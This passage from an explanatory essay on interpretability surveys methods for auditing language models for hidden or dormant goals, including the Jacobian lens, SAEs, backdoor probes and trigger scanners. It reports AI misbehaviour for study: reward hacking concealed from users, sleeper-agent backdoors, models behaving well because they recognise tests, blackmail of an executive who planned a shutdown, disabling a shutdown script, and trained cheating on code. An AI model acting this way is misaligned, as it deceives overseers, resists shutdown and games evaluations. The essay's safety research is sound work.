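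The results on reasoning are more surprising, since nothing about how the lens is built concerns reasoning. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the middle step to compute the answer, and that the swaps don't work simply because the "spider" vector contains a bit of "eight".

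The researchers then built vectors for the middle steps without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing in different ways. J-space explained roughly 10–15% of the variance of these vectors. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when J-space was clamped.

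These figures are a good argument against ranking parts of an activation by variance. The remainder still has a substantial effect, at 28%. Most of that effect passes through J-space later, so explaining only the J-space component at one layer would miss one of the causes of what J-space contains a few layers on.

A small component can have a large effect partly because the model amplifies it. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but gave the output directions of single neurons no such boost. In another of the invited commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, caution that the lens selects vectors that influence later tokens. They therefore expect these vectors to be unusually influential, even if each works through a different mechanism.

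### What models use without having it in J-space

A model can follow a grammatical rule without the rule's name appearing in J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two questions, one asking for the next word and the other for that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens anywhere in the passage. When the question was about the part of speech, related words appeared at three positions. The model also correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about time.

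Two further experiments add interventions. In the first, the researchers swapped the language of a passage, for example "Spanish" for "French". In the second, they changed the length of a line in characters, replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties. The table shows one passage from each experiment.

| Task | Visible in the lens? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
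| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None: it continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | None: it still notices a French sentence |
| State the length of the line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |
| Continue the text with line breaks | No | None: it breaks the line in the same place |

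The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the character count to wrap lines, so models apparently use the count in some form other than words like "forty".

When the model continued the Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in J-space but had no detectable effect on which language it wrote in. As with probes, finding a word in J-space doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

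The role of a word can also differ between layers. Following a suggestion from Dehaene and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers gave a model passages that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked it either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to say "France" when asked for the implied country. But when asked for a different country, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often.

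Finally, the researchers suppressed J-space more generally. At each token, over a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except any for words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed far less. On a set of fourteen tasks, the results varied widely:

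- Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical were almost unaffected.
- Summarizing, translating, completing analogies, recalling facts without options and writing sonnets fell well below the level of an unedited Haiku 4.5.

Math problems were in between. The model did much better when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them in J-space.

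The edited model still wrote fluently, but fluent text can be generic. In one medical passage it lost track of what the paper was about, so J-space matters for more than puzzles. But the model handles grammar, which language to write in and where to break lines without J-space, and these affect the output too. The model therefore uses more than it can report, and explaining J-space would meet only part of the functional aim. The researchers warn that a harmful behavior might also bypass J-space if training had made it automatic enough.

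### Concepts that have no token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. The idea of a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put them together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. For example, it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating that the spider has eight legs.

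The researchers tested whether a single swap changes the answers to several questions, such as whether replacing "France" with "China" changes the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and failures were concentrated where the original word was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them as it does other J-space content but in directions that don't match the number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

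Butlin and colleagues therefore separate J-space from what they call W-space, the full set of representations that a model can access flexibly, if there is one. J-space would approximate W-space, with several vectors for "dog" in different spellings and languages and perhaps none for "sheepdog". On this view, the 10% figure is the share of variance that the lens's vocabulary covers. The share that a model could report in phrases and sentences may be larger, but nobody has measured it.

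A J-lens for a model with a different vocabulary can reveal different concepts. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built one for the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B, whose tokenizer has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". An English vocabulary would have no single token for such a concept. These tokens appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, and steering against them made the model miss jokes. When the prompt said that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the model normally explained the pun, but with steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. The result is preliminary, and the team selected the example completions by hand.

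Even when the lens gives a sensible word, that word can hide differences that affect behavior. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used the lens on Qwen3-32B. In each of 31 languages, they found the direction that separates the model's default assistant persona from role-play. In 26 languages, the first J-lens vector in the direction's decomposition was "recommendations" or "policies". Yet the directions' cosine similarities to the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Steering the model away from the assistant persona along a language's own direction produced harmful help slightly more often than steering along the English direction, by 2.1 percentage points.

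### Replications on other models

Anthropic asked Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to write the review. Nanda finds the main claim convincing, that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

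The team's own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. The lens found the expected intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, and swaps weakly affected what the model reported. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the experimenters made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping in the new answer always worked better than swapping in the new middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the one for "France" plus a "capital city" direction, the model can answer without taking two steps, and swapping "France" works partly because it also shifts "Paris". Anthropic's depth comparison is evidence that Claude does take both steps, but the Qwen result shows that a successful swap alone doesn't establish this.

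Another independent replication reproduced five of six main findings in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, most clearly in the largest.

The J-lens performed poorly when it was tried on GPT-2. It predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, where it won at the remaining layer by a single rank. Fitting it on more text didn't help. These results don't count against the J-lens, because it is also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude. It is meant to show what the model is working with, and a lens that showed only the upcoming output would hide that. The J-lens also lost at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is a bigger problem for it. But neither test looked for unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on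 GPT-2. The attempt is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on small models, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

In the GPT-2 tests, the J-lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers when the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of its entries. But across 60 prompts, this trimmed lens had only nine different top guesses, all filler such as commas, and guessing common tokens scores well whatever the activation contains. The surviving entries came from the coordinates with massive activations.

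Work on the open model Gemma-4-31B found a similar problem in measuring which directions have the most influence. When influence was measured by the size of the change in the final activation, a few directions seemed to have nearly all of it, but steering along them did very little. The model's last rescaling step shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others, so these large changes hardly affect the token scores. Measuring the change in scores fixed this problem, but the early layers looked alike because their top directions each added a tiny amount to the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the test text. This similarity was spurious, and it went away with a measure that gives more weight to tokens the model might produce.

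Anthropic had used a similar comparison between layers to help decide where J-space starts to matter, so part of that evidence may be spurious in Claude too. A test that doesn't involve the lens also supports the boundary. The researchers fed the model a blend of two country names, in varying proportions. Up to about 38% of the way through the layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. After that, it jumped to one country or the other.

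## Goals that may be dormant during testing, and the case for each aim

Swaps and ablations show how a model uses information, but only on the inputs that researchers try. A goal could be dormant, meaning that it has no effect on behavior for any of those inputs but drives behavior on others. For instance, a model might behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its prompt, or until it controls a real bank account. Dormant goals are the best reason to explain everything that activations contain, and the biggest problem for the view that auditors should explain only what drives behavior.

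### The argument for explaining only what drives behavior

The functional argument goes as follows:

1. A goal matters only if it can drive behavior.
2. Structure that never drives behavior is harmless.
3. Auditors have limited time, and whatever they spend on harmless structure they can't spend on the rest.
4. Auditors should therefore explain the structure that drives behavior and leave out everything else.

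The third premise is easy to support. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 250 working years. AI systems can write and read labels for the features, but someone still has to decide which ones to follow up. Sarkar and Deka also found that most latents in a large dictionary have little effect individually.

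The second premise is true if "never" covers every input the model could receive. But an audit can only show that a piece of structure had no effect when the model processed the tested inputs, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to extend that result to all possible inputs.

### "Never" over which inputs

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls an input dangerous if an AI that received it would have a genuine chance to go rogue and succeed, and safe if it wouldn't. Developers can't safely test a model on dangerous inputs, because a single failure could be catastrophic, so they have to predict what it will do from its behavior on safe ones. Structure that matters only on dangerous inputs may therefore look inert in every audit, however many interventions the auditor runs. Carlsmith proposes studying how behavior carries over between different kinds of safe input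 until developers can predict how it will carry over to dangerous ones. Interpretability is one of several tools for this.

Dormant structure also occurs in more ordinary cases. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seem to work much like a backdoor, a behavior trained into a model to appear only when a trigger is present. If an auditor used only test questions that the model now gets wrong, the knowledge would seem to have no effect, and a functional explanation would leave it out, even though the auditor would presumably want to know that it was still there.

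The choice of inputs also affects milder claims. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters replies that such a result depends on the texts used, and suggests repeating the work on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The writer also proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. This is a good test for auditors because it favors explanations that work in unfamiliar situations.

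### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

Perhaps auditors could solve the problem by using much more text. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million. When it is active, its squared size is a tenth of the total variance of the activations, which is very large for a single feature, and it shifts the model's output by 5 nats, which is enough to change the answer completely. Averaged over ordinary text, its contributions are

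share of variance ≈ 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

effect on output = 0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 nats

An explanation that leaves the feature out loses one ten-millionth of the variance, and its behavioral score worsens by five millionths of a nat. The SAEs in Delisle and Tan's table raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.115 nats, at least 16,000 times as much. Nobody could tell from the variance score or the behavioral score whether the explanation included the feature. So researchers who aim for full coverage are no better protected than those who aim for a functional explanation if they measure success by an average over ordinary text.

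The sample may not contain the feature. If its appearances are independent, a sample of 150,000 tokens has a 14% chance of including even one, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million tokens. One example would also have little effect on an SAE's training. A latent for this feature would reduce the average squared error by one ten-millionth of the variance. A latent for a fine detail that is active on 1% of tokens, with a squared size of one ten-thousandth of the variance, would reduce it ten times as much. Training therefore favors the detail, which is one reason dictionaries miss rare features.

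Researchers can avoid the averaging by reporting a feature's effect only on the tokens where it is active, which here would be the full 5 nats, but they first need some of those tokens. If a tenth of the test tokens activated the feature, even the average effect would be 0.5 nats, which would be hard to overlook. To assemble such a test set, though, the auditor would have to know roughly what the trigger is. A trigger chosen to be secret may never occur in ordinary text, and then testing on more ordinary text won't help.

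### The argument for explaining everything

The argument for full coverage is that an auditor doesn't know what a hidden goal would look like, so a search for particular goals may miss it. Tests of behavior may miss it too, because the goal may be inert on every input in the audit. Anything the auditor leaves unexplained could therefore be part of the goal, so the only safe course is to explain everything.

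*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which Olah co-wrote, gave an early version of this argument. Its authors wanted to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Such a claim is about all of the model's features, so they thought being able to list every feature would help. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah therefore treats solving superposition as the foundation for the field's larger ambitions.

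Amodei describes the goal as an "MRI for AI", a checkup that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He compares asking a model about such tendencies to asking people whether they are terrorists. Anthropic's target was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a more modest standard than explaining everything, because a checkup could find most problems while leaving large parts of the model unexplained.

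Some practical experience supports the first step of the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural language autoencoder only to reconstruct activations, but it revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested without being directed to look for it.

The conclusion is harder to act on because coverage is never complete. Amodei thinks that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features would be about 3% of the total or less. Dictionaries also tend to learn common features first, so this sample is skewed toward them. An auditor would learn something important by finding a feature that represents a hidden goal, but very little by finding none.

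A goal can be dormant in two ways, and explaining every activation helps only with the first, in which the activations already contain something relevant but the model doesn't act on it yet. For example, the model described earlier records whether its user is a government employee, and a complete explanation of its activations would include that record.

In the second case, the activations contain nothing relevant to the goal until the trigger arrives, because the mechanism in the weights that would produce the bad behavior stays off on any other input. An auditor could therefore explain every activation in the audit perfectly and still miss the goal. To detect it, the auditor would have to examine the weights or find a way to trigger the mechanism.

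### Representing deception and intending it

A complete and correct list of any capable model's features would include deception. A model can't follow a detective novel without representing that a character is lying, and it needs the same concept to spot a fraudulent invoice or explain why a sales pitch is dishonest. An auditor therefore can't certify a model that understands people as safe by showing that none of its features represent deception.

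The auditor would have to learn what the model does with the feature, because a label can mislead, as the security-risk latents in Claude Mythos Preview did. The auditor can remove the feature when it is active and check whether this changes only the account of the butler, if the model is summarizing the novel, or the report's claims, if the model is reporting on its own work. These experiments test what drives behavior, so an auditor with a complete list of features would still need functional methods.

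### Bringing out dormant behavior without its trigger

Removing a dormant feature on an ordinary input usually does nothing, because the feature isn't active. Adding the feature may show what it would do if it were active. Researchers pursuing the functional aim can therefore investigate behavior that the inputs in an audit don't trigger.

In the best-known case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference in their activations while the model ran. This raised the rate of misaligned behavior to about 8%. The researchers understood very little else about the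 model's internals, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

The true rate could be higher than 8% because the edit only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower because any strong edit can cause bad behavior as a side effect. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the result depends heavily on the vector. The researchers also knew what to suppress. With a goal nobody had guessed, they wouldn't have known which prompts to compare.

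In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions found with known backdoors also work on other backdoors. They planted seven backdoors in copies of Qwen3-8B. For three of them, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE latents whose average strength differed most. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists. They then tested these five on the other four backdoors, suppressing each latent on triggered prompts to see if the bad behavior stopped, and amplifying it on clean prompts to see if the behavior appeared. The table gives the best result from any of the five latents.

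| Backdoor not used to choose the latents | Reduction when suppressed | Behavior on clean prompts when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice for users in one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels (fine-tuning) | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment labels (direct weight edit) | 42% | 30% |

These results are encouraging because the researchers didn't use the triggers of these four backdoors to choose the latents. But in two of the four rows, the latent that worked best when suppressed was not the one that worked best when amplified, and none of the five latents had a strong effect in both directions on all four backdoors. The sentiment results are less impressive than the advice results, because an edit that only confuses the model could make it choose the wrong label of the two. The method also started from three backdoors with known triggers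 and a clean copy of the model, neither of which an auditor would have when examining a goal that arose by accident in training.

Another approach is to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or the target behavior in advance. For backdoors with a fixed output, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about a fifth. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest had 14 billion parameters.

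An auditor may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that looks for groups of prompts on which a suspect model's activations still differ from a reference after fine-tuning to match them. The trigger group stood out sharply in all eight backdoored models tested, and so did some related groups. For example, one model's trigger was a user expressing obsession with Harry Potter, and the method also picked out prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter and prompts about obsession with another fictional franchise.

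This somewhat improves an auditor's odds of detecting a rare trigger, because the auditor is more likely to come across inputs near the trigger than the trigger itself. The unexplained part of the activations also helped to locate a hidden behavior in this case. But all of these experiments used backdoors that researchers or attackers had planted, usually with a topic or phrase as the trigger. If a goal becomes active only when a model has real power, there may be no safe inputs near its trigger.

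### Warning without explaining

A detector only has to signal when something is wrong, so a probe can serve as one even if it reads information the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, makes a similar point about safety filters, whose main job is to flag danger, not to discover its mechanism.

Its example is an experiment from 2024 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave the year as 2024. They collected the model's activations on contrasting pairs of short texts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two averages gave a direction *u*. For each new prompt, they took the activation *h* at the last token and computed

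score = *h* · *u*

The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, yet the score separated prompts on which the model was about to misbehave from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

The probe works only when the trigger is in the prompt, so if an audit never included the trigger, the score would stay low and the model would look safe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting that a model is about to misbehave as separate problems. A probe like this is more useful for monitoring a model after release than for clearing it beforehand.

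Mahmoud and colleagues ran the broadest follow-up of these studies. They rebuilt the 2024 probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on a range of backdoors in six models. They compared it with a classifier that reads ten SAE latents and with the best single latent. The table shows AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones, using the better of two versions of the probe.

| Model | Best single latent | Classifier on ten latents | 2024-style probe |
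|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The probe's scores are far below 99%. The test was harder than in 2024, because Mahmoud and colleagues applied each detector from one backdoor to the others without adjusting it. Some of the backdoors, such as wrong sentiment labels, also have little to do with whether a model represents its own behavior as dangerous. Still, the near-perfect result of 2024 evidently doesn't extend to backdoors in general. The first column favors the SAE because it reports the best of several latents. The classifier is a fairer comparison, and it beat the probe clearly on two models, modestly on three others (by about 0.01 on Llama) and not at all on Qwen3-32B.

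Rare triggers are also a problem for detectors. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger, and a detector catches 99% of those prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million prompts, it will probably catch the one with the trigger and also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A developer could accept this if a second, more careful check took little time and compute. Otherwise the false-alarm rate would have to be closer to one in a million, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee.

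A detector can also succeed on a benchmark for the wrong reason. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie. It could do very well on a test set full of such cases and still miss strategic deception. To learn what a detector reacts to, researchers have to explain at least a little of what it reads, so detection doesn't entirely remove the need for explanation.

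### The pragmatic turn and the defense of full understanding

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its argument is partly about measurement. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity in SAEs, which it later called a significant tactical error because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error would let them do. It learned more from trying to use SAEs. For example, it found that they mostly failed to make probes generalize better but did reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place.

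Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Broad tools can therefore help in the situation that the full-coverage argument describes, but they provide ideas and don't prove that nothing is missing. Nanda considers it a narrow ambition to reverse-engineer a model fully enough to rule out deception.

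The pragmatic approach sometimes doesn't require examining the model's internals. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This convincingly explains a behavior that people had already seen, but a dormant goal, by definition, hasn't produced any behavior to investigate.

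Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which presents a personal view and not OpenAI's. Gao gives two reasons. First, full understanding can distinguish hypotheses that can't be told apart from outward behavior, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao compares this to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. Second, people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on future models.

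Gao also argues that full understanding is precise enough to measure. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Explanations have improved by these standards. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behavior with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of about the same complexity with around half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained those models from scratch to be easier to understand, and Gao acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests. Performance tests also average over a body of text, so an explanation could pass them and still leave out a rare trigger.

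A commenter on the essay raised the more basic objection that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model could overturn the answer. The commenter thought this was unattainable, and that someone who settles for robust answers is no different from someone doing pragmatic interpretability. The second point seems too strong, because two people can both accept uncertainty and still disagree about whether to spend the next few years understanding small models thoroughly or finding particular problems in large ones. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to future systems.

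A year after Google DeepMind, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models think and generalize. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative, and Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that this reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" then and what led to its decision.

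These reasons are mostly about urgency, so the announcement is weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. Investigating an incident is also easier in one important way than auditing for a dormant goal, because investigators have an input on which the model misbehaved. The team's work on monitoring is more relevant to dormant goals, since a monitor can be running when a trigger first appears.

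## What audits of models with hidden goals have found

Nobody knows for certain what a real model's goals are, so an auditor can't check their findings against the right answer. Researchers therefore test auditing tools on models in which they have planted a goal. Tools that read activations have found some of these goals, but in the largest comparison they did worse than tools that prompted the model in many different ways.

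### The blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game between two groups of researchers. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which are AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The group invented 52 mistakes reward models might make, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate. They taught the model that reward models make these mistakes and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited others it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than 47 separate habits. The group also trained it not to admit why it behaved this way.

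Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. After some open exploration, each team received one of the odd behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the few training documents about reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list of mistakes or ask the model for it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

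Some teams used SAEs, which are meant to cover everything a model represents. The best-performing team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents until it found one that responds to training documents about reward models' mistakes. Anthropic later ran the same sentence through a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and found those documents equally well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly, so matching by topic was enough to find them without looking inside the model.

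SAEs did better in another test. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why it is there. Searching the training data for similar text finds only more recipes, but the latents active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched these latents on and off and found that they were a cause of the chocolate. Without this functional test, the researchers would have had only a suggestive correlation.

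The teams also learned a good deal without looking inside the model. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When a team started the model's answer with the opening of a fake private scratchpad, the text that followed sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding the subject of reward models. The model was also more likely to reveal hidden information when writing the user's side of a conversation, because its training to conceal that information covered only the assistant's side. Anthropic didn't claim to have shown that interpretability helps audits in practice, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

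### Finding the goal without the training data

Developers of a real model may not have a small set of documents that explains what went wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the same planted goal from activations alone. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Bricken and colleagues had found that such agents succeed with an SAE trained on text that includes the planted documents but fail with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used only generic text to train an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), two tools meant to explain everything a model represents.

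According to Anthropic's summary of the work, agents without access to the training data found the underlying goal in 12–15% of attempts when they had the NLA. Without the NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its quirks, such as adding chocolate, and applied the NLA to the response. The explanations described the quirk as an example of known biases in reward models. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the quirks had in common, and didn't help them find many more.

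The NLA's verbalizer may have recalled the planted documents from its own memory instead of reading them from the activation, because it began as a copy of the misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out knowledge the model already had. The activation does seem to matter, because an NLA for a later layer never mentioned reward models, although it often mentioned individual biases. But an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

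The researchers also changed the grading. They thought the grader from the earlier work gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to its instructions. They applied the same rules to every run. The change is reasonable, but it could favor an NLA over a tool that leads the agent to documents.

When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did worse when they could search all the training data, because they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and looked there. The NLA did help in that case. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

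### Words for a hidden goal

The Jacobian lens is closer to the functional aim, because it selects directions by their average effect on the words a model later outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it to the model from the auditing game. Among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of each response, "reward" and "bias" appeared consistently, and most often on prompts that brought out a quirk. They also appeared on prompts where the goal is irrelevant, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a version of the model without the planted goal, and the older logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model.

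The arithmetic prompt weakens one objection to the functional aim. A tool that selects structure by its effect on behavior can still detect a goal on an input where the goal has no effect, as long as the tool's directions affect behavior on other inputs. This works only if the model represents the goal at that moment, in a form close to single words.

The researchers also knew which two words to count. Most words on these lists were ordinary for an assistant, such as "chat" and "prompt", and an auditor who didn't know the answer might easily overlook "bias". The comparison is convincing because the researchers had a clean version of the model, which an auditor won't always have.

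They also tested a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. It was trained first on documents about ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training. They gave each version of the model 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens. When they forced the response to begin with "I", these words were common in all three versions and almost absent from a model with none of this training. For example, they dominated the list when the user asked for a function to check credit card numbers, even though the request included no test to cheat on.

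The signal was already strong when the model had only read about cheating. Reinforcement learning made it stronger, and safety training partly reduced it. The words the lens showed may therefore reflect what the model had read about as well as what it was inclined to do. The lens showed no signal on requests that didn't involve code. This fits the model's misbehavior, but an auditor who only chatted with the model would have seen no warning.

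The strongest evidence comes from an intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model with no planted goal. In a well-known test, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about 27 words related to testing and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

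| | Unedited model | Test-related words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Once the model no longer recognized the test, it resorted to blackmail in 7% of runs, a tendency that had been hidden during the original test. In most of the other runs, the edited model still refused and gave ethical reasons. As in the steering experiment on the same model, some of the bad behavior could be a side effect of the edit, and removing the same number of unrelated words would be a useful control. Still, in some of its written reasoning, the edited model treated the shutdown as real and blackmail as its only option, which one wouldn't expect from random damage.

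### How often a model suspects a test

Removing words helps only if an auditor already suspects that the model recognizes tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 does so. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each, and had another model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They flagged a response if at least one of its explanations was judged to do so.

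Anthropic reports that this flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model's output never expressed any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1% on real conversations with users.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule for flagging a response. If a share *p* of explanations is flagged by mistake, independently of one another, the share of responses flagged is

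1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

An error rate of 0.6% per explanation would be enough to flag 26% of responses. But under the same rule, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. So mistakes alone probably don't explain the 26%, unless they are much more common on benchmark problems than on other coding work. Some explanations even included the benchmark's name, but recognizing a famous set of problems is different from suspecting a test of one's honesty.

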